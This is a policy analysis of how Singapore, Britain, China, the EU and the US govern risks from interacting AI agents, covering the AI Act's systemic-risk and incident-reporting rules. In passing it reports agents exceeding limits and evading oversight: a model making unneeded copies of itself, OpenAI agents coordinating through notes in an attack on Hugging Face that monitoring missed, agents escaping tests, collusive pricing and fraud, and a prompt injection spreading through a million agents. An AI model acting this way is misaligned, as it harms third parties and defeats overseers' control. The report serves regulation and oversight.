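The study argues that this infrastructure will be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents are in use. It gives no cost estimates, but the argument is plausible for IDs, because companies would otherwise have to replace systems that already depend on incompatible IDs. The argument is less persuasive for monitoring the whole web, since nobody yet knows which patterns to look for.

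### Singapore: guidance and a principle

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the framework warns that coordination between agents can have unpredictable outcomes and effects that cascade through a system. It calls on organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond limits the user has set.

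Rules that require a person's approval work best for a single consequential action, such as a large payment. If a hundred agents each made a small purchase and together exhausted a supplier's stock, these rules could miss the problem because no single purchase would look important enough for a person to review. Reid and colleagues cite the framework, which is guidance from a public authority, for two measures better suited to groups of agents: tagging each piece of data or instruction with its origin as it passes between agents, and mapping which data will move between organisations.

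The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Its contributors included staff of the British, Japanese and Korean AI institutes and the EU's AI Office, who took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers. The main report sets research priorities, and a companion report on managing the risks of agents offers ten principles. The sixth is "multi-agent stability", which means that a system can withstand failures caused by interactions between agents.

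The companion report divides the work of applying this principle between those who build agents and those who put them to use:

- Developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context. They should also work out in advance how errors could spread, build up over time, feed back on themselves, or strike several agents at once through a shared component.
- Deployers should keep within the limits that developers set. They should also test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact.
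- Both should help design safety controls for the whole system and test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

Some companies already apply controls of this kind. Anthropic's service for managing agents limits how many can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work down a chain of other agents, and it keeps each subagent's working information separate. A company can set such limits without predicting exactly what will go wrong, but they apply only to agents on its own service.

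The companion report names the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report and lists its three failure modes, but the definition of multi-agent stability is narrower, covering coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades. According to the conclusion, the report also does not address agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue misaligned goals. The sixth principle gives developers no advice on what to do about pricing agents that collude.

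The companion report counts as guidance on the four-step scale because it tells particular groups what to do. However, this guidance comes from a meeting of experts, and the Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". The companion report also acknowledges that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for more familiar security problems.

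### Britain: regulators and the AI Security Institute

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together Britain's competition, finance, data and communications regulators, published a paper on agentic AI in March 2026. The paper carries a disclaimer about policy, so it does not change companies' obligations. The regulators' existing powers, such as the competition regulator's power to investigate collusion, matter more than the paper.

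The AI Security Institute has studied how agents can affect one another through the tools they use. Many agents find tools on servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Reid and colleagues report that the institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of these tools in early 2025 and 62% a year later, with coding agents writing most of them. Even an agent that never communicates with other agents may therefore depend on their work, and a flaw in one popular tool could reach many organisations that have no dealings with each other. The finding is evidence that guidance could draw on, but it does not show how often such flaws occur.

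Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance worked together on guidance about adopting agentic AI. The companion report says this guidance presents emergent behaviour and cascading failures among agents as a key challenge. The guidance treats interaction mainly as a security matter, which works better for attacks that spread between agents than for collusion that benefits the agents' owners.

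### China: a test of collusion without a rating

In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for seven dangers, including collusion. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. For most dangers, it places models in a green, yellow or red zone. It allows routine use with monitoring for green, and recommends stronger safeguards for yellow and suspending development or use for red.

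The method rates each model, so it works best for something that one model does by itself, such as self-replication. To study this, the researchers gave each model ten attempts at managing an overloaded computer service. In all ten attempts, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b made more copies of itself than the task needed, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

The collusion test concerned fraud in which several agents work together, using tricks such as impersonation to obtain money or sensitive information. Shanghai AI Lab assigned it no zone because, the researchers explained, collusion is a systemic risk that they could not assess from the relationship between a model's capability and its risk alone. This is sensible, because a model that is harmless among honest partners might join in a fraud if its partners were dishonest, but it leaves the test without a recommended response.

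The researchers reported that safety scores for collusion had gradually declined in newer models and called for more attention to the problem. The trend is worth following up, but it covers models available by 10 July 2025, which developers have since replaced. The fraud scenario also provides little evidence about tacit price-fixing, where agents deceive nobody and may not communicate. The report recognises collusion as a danger worth testing for but offers little guidance on it.

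### Two kinds of joint testing

"Joint testing" can mean that institutes in several countries run the same test, or that one test includes agents from several organisations. The first is easier. Shanghai AI Lab lists Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, among its evaluation tools, so laboratories on different sides of a political divide can already use the same methods. This helps them compare results and spot mistakes.

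Testing agents together is harder, because companies have to bring them to a shared environment. Reid and colleagues want permanent test sites where agents from different owners interact over long periods and the owners share the results. A company that can't get access to its partners' agents can build imitations, but the test depends on the company's guesses about how the real ones work. The company might assume, for instance, that a supplier's agent always reports its stock honestly, and never discover how its own agent responds to a lie.

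The companion report in Singapore makes testing across deployments a shared responsibility but does not name anyone to organise it. AI safety institutes would be a natural choice. They do not sell agents, so companies might trust them with designs they would not show a competitor. The international network of institutes could also bring together agents from different countries. But an institute that relies on voluntary access would need companies to agree, and those with the most to hide could refuse.

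### Has advice become law?

The companion report uses "mandate" for the EU's AI Act, which is law, but also for advisory frameworks from Singapore and from TC260, a Chinese standards committee. Its evidence that governments agree includes a request for information from the American standards centre, which sought comments on threats from interacting agents and imposed no requirements. A reader who counted all of these as rules would greatly overestimate how much governments have regulated.

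TC260 may be the closest to turning advice into requirements. It has described several multi-agent failures in a research report and is now developing a Basic Specification for Agent Safety. According to the companion report, the specification sets out security requirements for an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions, which are all parts of a single agent. A specification limited to these could make each agent safer without requiring anyone to test what several agents do together.

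## Do the EU's systemic-risk duties for AI models reach interacting agents?

The European Union's AI Act only partly covers interacting agents. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI as possible sources of those risks. But a company that considers these sources and finds no systemic risk does not have to test for them. The rules also suit many agents running on one company's model much better than agents from several companies.

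### What counts as a systemic risk

The definition in Article 3(65), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has three parts:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
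- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that develops a model to the businesses that build products on it.

The first part is the hardest for risks from interaction to meet. The two booksellers' runaway prices, for example, involved no AI model. It makes more sense to read "specific" as asking whether the most advanced models make a risk substantially worse than as requiring that weaker systems could never cause the harm. The stricter reading would exclude almost every failure of interaction, but it would also exclude cyberattacks, which the code of practice treats as a systemic risk. On the looser reading, conflict and collusion have a stronger case for qualifying than miscoordination, because Hammond and colleagues expect conflict and collusion to grow as agents become more capable and miscoordination to shrink.

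The Act's introductory text offers some support for applying these duties to interacting agents. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists, as matters that need attention, "the effects of interaction and tool use" and events that set off a chain reaction. However, its examples of interaction are controlling physical systems and interfering with critical infrastructure, so the phrase may have little to do with agents dealing with one another. A recital can guide how a court reads the law, but it creates no duty.

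### The duties and the code of practice

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of models with systemic risk four duties. They must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests; assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources"; record and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

A software company that builds a purchasing agent on somebody else's model usually has none of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a company that modifies the model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. Other parts of the Act deal with finished systems, including high-risk ones.

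The four duties are broad. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) describes how providers can satisfy them. Its chapter on safety and security contains ten commitments for providers of the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission has confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, in a statement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, but signing does not conclusively prove compliance. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

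Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories of the code of practice. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only part of it and Meta refused to sign. Refusing does not exempt Meta from Article 55.

Interaction between AI systems appears in three places in the safety and security chapter:

| Where | What it lists | What a signatory must do |
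|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.2, on model propensities | "Colluding" with other AI; "mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI | Consider them as possible sources of systemic risk |
| Appendix 1.3.3, on affordances and context | Interactions with other AI; access to tools, including other AI | Consider them as possible sources of systemic risk |
| Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations | "Techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents" | Choose appropriate mitigations, which may or may not include these |

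A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, as distinct from the ability to do so. The listed propensities include all three failure modes from the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, but the Code's glossary defines none of them.

Measure 5.1 comes closest to what the Cooperative AI Foundation and its allies have asked for. It lists eight examples of mitigations, one of which is techniques for safe ecosystems, such as model IDs, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. But the examples are joined by "and/or", so a signatory can satisfy the measure without adopting any of these techniques.

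Appendix 1.4 requires every signatory to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. None is about interaction between agents. The loss-of-control entry covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model". It lists self-replication and deception as possible causes but does not mention coordination with other AI.

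In an FAQ answer, the European Commission cites Measure 5.1 and the entry on interactions as examples of provisions that cover the use of agents. It does not cite the entries on collusion and conflict, but these still apply because the answer gives only examples. The Commission also called its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

### Must a company test its model for collusion?

Appendix 1.3 could be read as a list of things to test, and parts of the Act and the Code support that reading. The Act requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risks. The Code calls for evaluations of a model's propensities and lists collusion as one of them. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

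The order of the steps counts against this reading. A signatory first lists the risks that its model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It then examines each risk's nature and sources and decides which are systemic. It evaluates only those risks and the four in Appendix 1.4. A signatory could consider collusion at the first stage, decide that it creates no systemic risk, and never evaluate it.

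The list is also too varied to be a set of compulsory tests. Its 37 entries include a model's ability to process images and sound, and its number of users. These can make a danger worse, but nobody would run a separate safety test for each.

A company that rules out collusion as a risk must still send a report describing how it identified risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can then ask for the company's reasoning, an opportunity it would not have if the Code had left collusion out.

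The duty is much stronger when interaction contributes to one of the four risks that companies must always assess. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents, for example, involved cyber offence, which is one of the four. Every signatory must evaluate its model for cyber offence using state-of-the-art methods and take account of information about serious incidents. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that one agent alone probably could not have. A company that now tested its model's hacking ability with only one agent at a time would struggle to defend that method as state of the art.

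The Code gives no similar basis for treating price collusion as a systemic risk. A provider could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because simple algorithms can also keep prices high. The Code mentions "economic security" as an example of what a systemic risk could threaten, but high prices for a few products would be unlikely to threaten it.

### A shortage caused by two companies' models

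In a hypothetical antibiotic shortage, a wholesaler can supply 1,000 packs a week. Hospitals' purchasing agents, built on company A's model, normally order 400 packs, and pharmacies' agents, built on company B's model, order another 400. Every agent has instructions never to run out, so it raises its order by half when it sees the wholesaler's stock dip.

If only the hospitals' agents react, total orders are 600 + 400 = 1,000 packs, which the wholesaler can fill. If both groups react, orders rise to 1,200 and the wholesaler is 200 packs short. As the stock falls further, the agents order still more. Suppose this happens in many EU countries, some patients go without treatment, and A and B have both signed the Code.

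**Identification.** A and B must each consider risks to public health, including those that could arise from conflict and interaction. Either could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced models because an ordinary stock program would have caused the same shortage. It would then have no duty to analyse the risk further. That conclusion would be easier to challenge if the shortage depended on the agents' ability to plan ahead, for example by finding hidden stock and reserving it months in advance.

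A might also argue that the risk does not stem from its model, because its agents caused no shortage by themselves. This defence is weak because Article 55 covers risks from a model's use. Samwald and colleagues define use to include use by others, and they list interaction with other AI among the sources of risk. If each company could blame the other, neither would have to address a risk that both could foresee.

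**Analysis.** If A does identify the shortage as a systemic risk, it must work out how a shortage could develop, evaluate its model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and monitor the model once it is on sale. But the measures on analysis don't require A to test its model together with B's, or B to help. They only encourage companies to cooperate.

The provision on independent evaluators could get around this. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models to monitor systemic risk. Each company sets its own selection criteria, so a research group would need both A and B to accept its application. It could then run the two models against each other without either company having to show its model to a competitor.

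**Mitigation.** A may proceed only if it judges the risk from its model acceptable. It could train the model not to hoard, limit how customers use it, or withdraw it. But if A's agents order less, B's may take the packs they leave. A limit on orders at the wholesaler would restrain both companies' agents, but Article 55 gives the wholesaler no duties, and the Code does not require A and B to agree on a common limit.

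If A suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model's involvement led to a death, even indirectly, it must send an initial report within ten days of becoming aware of that involvement. For serious harm to someone's health, the deadline is fifteen days. B has the same deadlines. Empty shelves would probably not count as a serious incident unless they caused a harm listed in the Act, such as serious harm to health or property.

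The initial report must describe the chain of events, and the final report must also analyse the root cause, but only to the best of the company's knowledge. A may know nothing about the pharmacies' orders, and B may know nothing about the hospitals'. The AI Office receives both companies' reports, so it could compare them and see a connection that neither company could, but only if both companies had recognised that their models were involved.

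Other people could struggle to report the problem. A hospital cannot use the general complaints tool for a breach of Article 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The software company that built the hospital's agent can complain through a separate channel, and an employee of A or B can report anonymously as a whistleblower, but patients have neither option.

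### What signatories disclose about collusion

Signatories send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. If a published summary does not mention collusion, an outsider cannot tell whether the company tested for it, considered it and ruled it out, or never considered it.

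A useful disclosure would state which other models a company had tested its model with, how many agents were involved, and what they did. The company could also explain what result would make it delay a release. The Code asks for risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, but it allows other criteria for risks outside the four in Appendix 1.4 where such tiers are unsuitable. This exception suits interaction risks, because how dangerous a model is may depend on which other models it interacts with.

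The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence about practice at one signatory, OpenAI. The company's agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and its monitoring evidently did not stop this in time. That alone does not show a breach of Article 55, partly because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

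When enforcement began, the Commission named the large-scale harms that providers must address. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these were the four risks in Appendix 1.4 and threats to fundamental rights, but not interaction between agents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about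 Article 55.

The Commission's tone then sharpened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI providers should "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about incidents in which agents had escaped from tests. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices. None of these questions is directly about how agents work together, although a full answer about Hugging Face would have to describe that.

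Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that officials still lacked a complete picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This supports the case for monitoring groups of agents, because a company cannot report an interaction it has not noticed.

The companies may dispute whether the Act applies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers contest its reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment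 and affects the EU market.

The official's reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, which depends on how a company uses a model and when it puts it on the market. Article 55 does mention risks from a model's development, but it applies only if the model already falls under the Act. The reading does have practical appeal, since a model can harm the company it attacks whether or not it is on sale. The question matters for interacting agents because a laboratory can run thousands of them together long before it releases the model.

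In November, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Some headlines in October had already described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 55 is a duty on the four-step scale, and requests for information about it are not yet enforcement. If the AI Office reaches a decision about the Hugging Face attack, it could rely on cyber offence or loss of control without settling whether collusion between agents can itself be a systemic risk.

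## Do the EU's rules for AI systems and incident reporting cover harm from several agents?

The EU's AI Act covers harm from several agents only in part, and most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. Apart from its rules for general-purpose models, the Act regulates finished AI systems and puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk ones. These providers must look for foreseeable risks, monitor how their systems interact with other AI, and report serious incidents. But each provider is responsible only for its own system, and when two companies' agents jointly cause harm, nobody has to work out how they did so.

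### What providers of high-risk systems must do

EU rules classify an AI system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists high-risk uses such as employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure. Ordinary pricing and purchasing agents are not classified as high-risk. Nugteren points out that such agents can still influence a later high-risk decision, or together harm people, without any provider having to assess the combined risk.

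Article 9 requires providers to identify and analyse reasonably foreseeable risks. A company that sells a hiring agent will find it increasingly hard to argue that it could not foresee applications from other companies' agents. It is less clear how much testing would be enough. The Act treats a "substantial modification" as a distinct event, such as a new version, but an agent that learns and adapts slightly to its partners every day may never undergo one. Nugteren wants the European Commission to explain when such learning calls for a new assessment.

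Article 72(2), the Act's most direct rule on interaction, requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. This counts as a duty on the four-step scale. However, each provider can analyse only the interactions it sees, and the Act sets up no way to share the findings.

The details of monitoring plans are still open. The Commission must issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, instead of adopting a binding template, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Advocates could ask for the template to include a section on which other systems a provider's agent interacts with. Spain's AI supervisor has already published its own guide, which is built around indicators of a single system's performance, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

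Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
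- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only ten after a death and two after a disruption of infrastructure.

### When the duties start

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. Commentary from before summer 2026, including the article by Fernández Ashman and colleagues, gives the old date.

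The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 are probably delayed too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 9. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III.

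Some agents may be exempt for longer. Cooley explains that a provider takes on no new obligations by continuing to sell a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as the design stays materially the same. An agent released in 2027 that changes only by learning from its partners might therefore remain exempt.

Until December 2027, the Act's main reporting duty is the separate one for providers of the most advanced models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. They consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

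### The draft guidance and the objection to it

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how providers of high-risk systems should decide which incidents to report. In their response for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Fernández Ashman and colleagues objected that the Commission had assumed each incident involves one system and one occurrence. They asked the Commission to state that interaction with other AI can cause a system to behave unexpectedly, to count harm that builds up over many occurrences, and to let outsiders report incidents.

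The draft can cover harm from several agents, so the objection about several systems is only partly right. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, and the cause can be indirect. The incident does not have to be the only cause, so if two agents were both necessary for the harm, both could count. The test fails when more agents take part than are necessary to cause the harm. If three agents contribute to a shortage that any two of them would have caused, each provider can truthfully say that the shortage would have happened without its agent.

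A bigger obstacle is that something must first go wrong with the system. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as documented. Two agents can work as documented and still do harm together. The draft's examples do include "unexpected system behaviour", which, read broadly, could cover interactions between agents. The sentence the foundation requested would remove the doubt.

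In a footnote, the Commission quotes the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which would cover harm from several agents because it includes a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The Commission also says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible. However, the Act's own definition refers to "an AI system", and guidance cannot change the Act.

The point about cumulative harm is stronger, because the Commission wants reports of fundamental-rights breaches only when they are significant and large in scale. If agents from ten providers each contribute a tenth of a large-scale harm, the providers may each consider their own share too small to report.

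Outsiders have limited ways to report harm. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a box for an "other" submitter and a section for the person who first reported the problem, though the draft guidance describes no procedure for using them. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, but that is of little help to someone harmed by several systems that each complied with the Act.

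Even with better wording, the rules would not cover some of the foundation's own examples. Petrol pricing is not a high-risk use, and high prices are not on the list of serious harms. Another example is a chain of power cuts after someone feeds false data to the AI systems that control a grid. Under the draft, providers of AI for critical infrastructure would report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already require reports of the disruption itself. The disruption would also have to be irreversible, which excludes most failures that spread quickly and end the same day.

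The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the guidelines, so nobody can tell yet whether the foundation's submission changed anything. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, 2025), but the Omnibus removed much of the urgency. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also wrote, mistakenly, that the guidelines would be legally binding. Article 73 will bind providers, but the guidelines will only explain how the Commission interprets it, and a court could interpret it differently.

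### When linked agents count as one system

Two other drafts from May 2026 explicitly cover agents. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat components that together influence a high-risk decision as a single AI system, and Nugteren notes that this extends to agents whose linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. A company could not split a hiring tool into an agent that reads CVs, another that ranks them and a third that sends rejections, then argue that none of them is high-risk.

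This closes a loophole for companies that run several agents together. It does not cover a bank's agent negotiating with a customer's agent, because the two have separate owners and purposes. Extending the rule to them would also leave unclear who provides the combined "system", since neither company designed it or can change the other's half.

The second draft concerns Article 50, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI and has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Commission confirmed in the draft that the article covers agents and that an interaction can consist of actions as well as words. If a provider cannot tell whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such an interaction is likely.

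But Article 50 protects people who deal with AI, so it does little about agents that deal only with each other. A person who uses one agent may also never learn that it passed the question to others. Nugteren proposes requiring companies to disclose when several agents contributed to an output. Companies could do this at low cost, but most users could do little with the information.

### A hiring problem between two providers

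In a hypothetical case, a recruitment agency in Belgium uses company B's agent to choose which candidates to send to employers in France, and the employers use company A's agent to decide whom to interview. Once a month, B's agent learns to favour candidates like those the employers accepted, and A's agent learns to favour candidates like those the agency usually sends.

At first, both agents slightly prefer people without a long career break. Suppose each monthly round lowers the rate at which the agency sends candidates with a break, compared with equally qualified candidates, by 5%. After a year, the rate is

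0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

or little more than half that of the others. Many of the people affected are mothers, so this could well be unlawful discrimination. If a tester had frozen either agent, the other would have made one small adjustment and stopped.

Both agents are high-risk because they help decide who gets a job. If everyone noticed the problem after the rules took effect, there could be four reports:

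| Report from | Probable recipient | What it could describe | What it would omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the employers' provider | French authority | Fewer interviews for people with career breaks | Why the agency sent fewer of them |
| B, the agency's provider | Belgian authority | Fewer such people sent to employers | How A's agent learned from B's choices |
| The company behind A's model | AI Office | The model's tendency to copy past choices | A's monthly updates and B's agent |
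| The company behind B's model | AI Office | The same tendency in its own model | B's monthly updates and A's agent |

The companies that developed the models would report only if their models fell under the Act's systemic-risk rules. If A had also developed its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent under the Omnibus. A's two reports should then reach the same office, but that would not link them to B's.

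Nugteren concludes that no single authority would receive complete information. The Commission might come close, because national authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident and the AI Office is part of the Commission. But it could have all four reports without knowing they were related. The Commission's form has space for one registration number and one provider, and no field for other AI systems. If A knew about B's agent, it could mention that agent in the general description.

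In practice there might be no reports, because each agent works as documented and A and B could both conclude that they have had no incident. An equality organisation that surveyed applicants would have a better chance of noticing the pattern. Under the European Commission draft, market surveillance authorities tell the public bodies that protect fundamental rights about incidents affecting those rights, but the draft describes no way for those bodies to inform the authorities.

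Evidence could also disappear. Until it tells the authorities, a provider must not alter its system in a way that could affect a later investigation. But if A reports first and B doesn't know, B will keep updating its agent every month, and investigators may be unable to recreate the loop.

Even with complete records, the cause could be hard to find. In a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the best AI method identified the responsible agent only about half the time. According to Nugteren, human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the failures, and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Newer models may do better than those of 2025, but Zhang and colleagues assumed that a single agent was responsible for each failure, which isn't true in the hiring example.

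### Which fixes are worth the cost?

The easiest improvement would be to add two fields to the incident form, one for other AI systems involved and one for the reference number of any related report. Providers would sometimes leave them blank because they did not know the answer, but when they filled them in, the Commission could match reports with almost no extra work.

Joint investigations would need more resources. Nugteren wants the Commission to set out when providers must cooperate, what they must share and how the AI Office would coordinate them, starting with voluntary pilots. Sending information through the AI Office would be safer than having competitors exchange it directly, but the office would need staff and would have to act faster. Under the Omnibus, the office can take up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a system the office supervises.

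Pilots make sense because there is little experience to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, and that proposals for reporting systems often conflict in their design and goals.

Letting outsiders report would probably help most with slow harms like the one in the hiring example. But authorities would have to sort through mistaken and trivial reports, and that burden would conflict with BSA's request for proportionate rules. To limit it, Nugteren proposes accepting only substantiated notifications. For instance, an authority could ask for data from several applicants before opening a file.

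An investigator could use agent IDs to find out whose agents had dealt with one another, but not why the result was harmful. Shared IDs would depend on European standards. Late standards were a main reason for delaying the high-risk rules, so the IDs may not be ready by December 2027. In the meantime, A could record which company's system sent each application.

The most ambitious proposal is to treat agents as high-risk once they pass a threshold of autonomy, whatever their purpose. Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo (2025) call this a "Risk Jump". Nugteren thinks the principle deserves serious consideration, but would also look at whether an agent can start tasks unprompted and which tools it can use. An agent that only searches the web is very different from one that can move money.

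A threshold that ignored purpose would bring many purchasing and customer-service agents under Articles 9, 72 and 73. It would also impose the full set of high-risk duties on many harmless products, soon after legislators postponed those duties partly because compliance was harder than expected. It would probably need new legislation too, because Article 7 lets the Commission add high-risk uses only within the areas that the Act already lists.

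Autonomy is also a poor guide to this danger. The two booksellers' pricing rules had almost no autonomy, and their prices still ran out of control. The agents in the hiring example would already be high-risk, so a threshold would change nothing for them. For harm between providers, it would be better to start with the incident form and reports from outsiders, which the Commission could include in its final guidance without a new law.

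## What has the United States done?

US federal agencies have asked companies and researchers about risks from interacting agents, and have since published voluntary advice on identifying agents and containing them during tests. California has a binding law on the most advanced models, but it covers harm from interacting agents only when the harm is sudden and very large.

### The federal request for information

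The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidelines but does not regulate companies. On 8 January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to make AI agents secure, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Three of its questions concern interaction:

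- 1(e): Which threats affect multi-agent systems, as distinct from single agents?
- 2(b): How far does the effectiveness of security controls vary, including when agents work in multi-agent systems?
- 4(c)(v): How well do organisations manage the risks when their agents deal with other agents?

CAISI also listed nine questions that respondents with little time should prioritise, and none of these three was among them. It recognised the subject but did not treat it as urgent. The request counts as a mention on the four-step scale.

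CAISI limited the request to security, meaning threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. The request included threats from models that pursue the wrong goals even though nobody has tampered with them. That scope is broad enough to cover the attack on Hugging Face six months later. It would not cover two pricing agents that keep prices high, because they steal no data, corrupt no records and block nobody's access.

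CAISI also asked whether agents were widely deployed on the open internet and how to track the volume of their traffic, which suggests that the government knew little about agents in use.

### How far respondents took it up

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the responses for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, and counted more than 80 substantive ones. Respondents worried most about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. The review's ten main themes include agent identity but not harm from interaction between agents.

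Their index lists 16 responses, including OpenAI's, as answering question 1(e). The true number is higher, because many entries say only "1" without a letter, and the index omits one of the most detailed answers.

That answer came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) names miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and links to the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. This brought the 2025 report's argument into a federal consultation, but it does not show that any official accepted the argument.

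Hayum and colleagues draw on several of the same experiments. They add that in Gu and colleagues' experiment, the doctored image compromised all one million agents within 27 to 31 rounds of random one-to-one conversations. They concede that real networks are less uniform.

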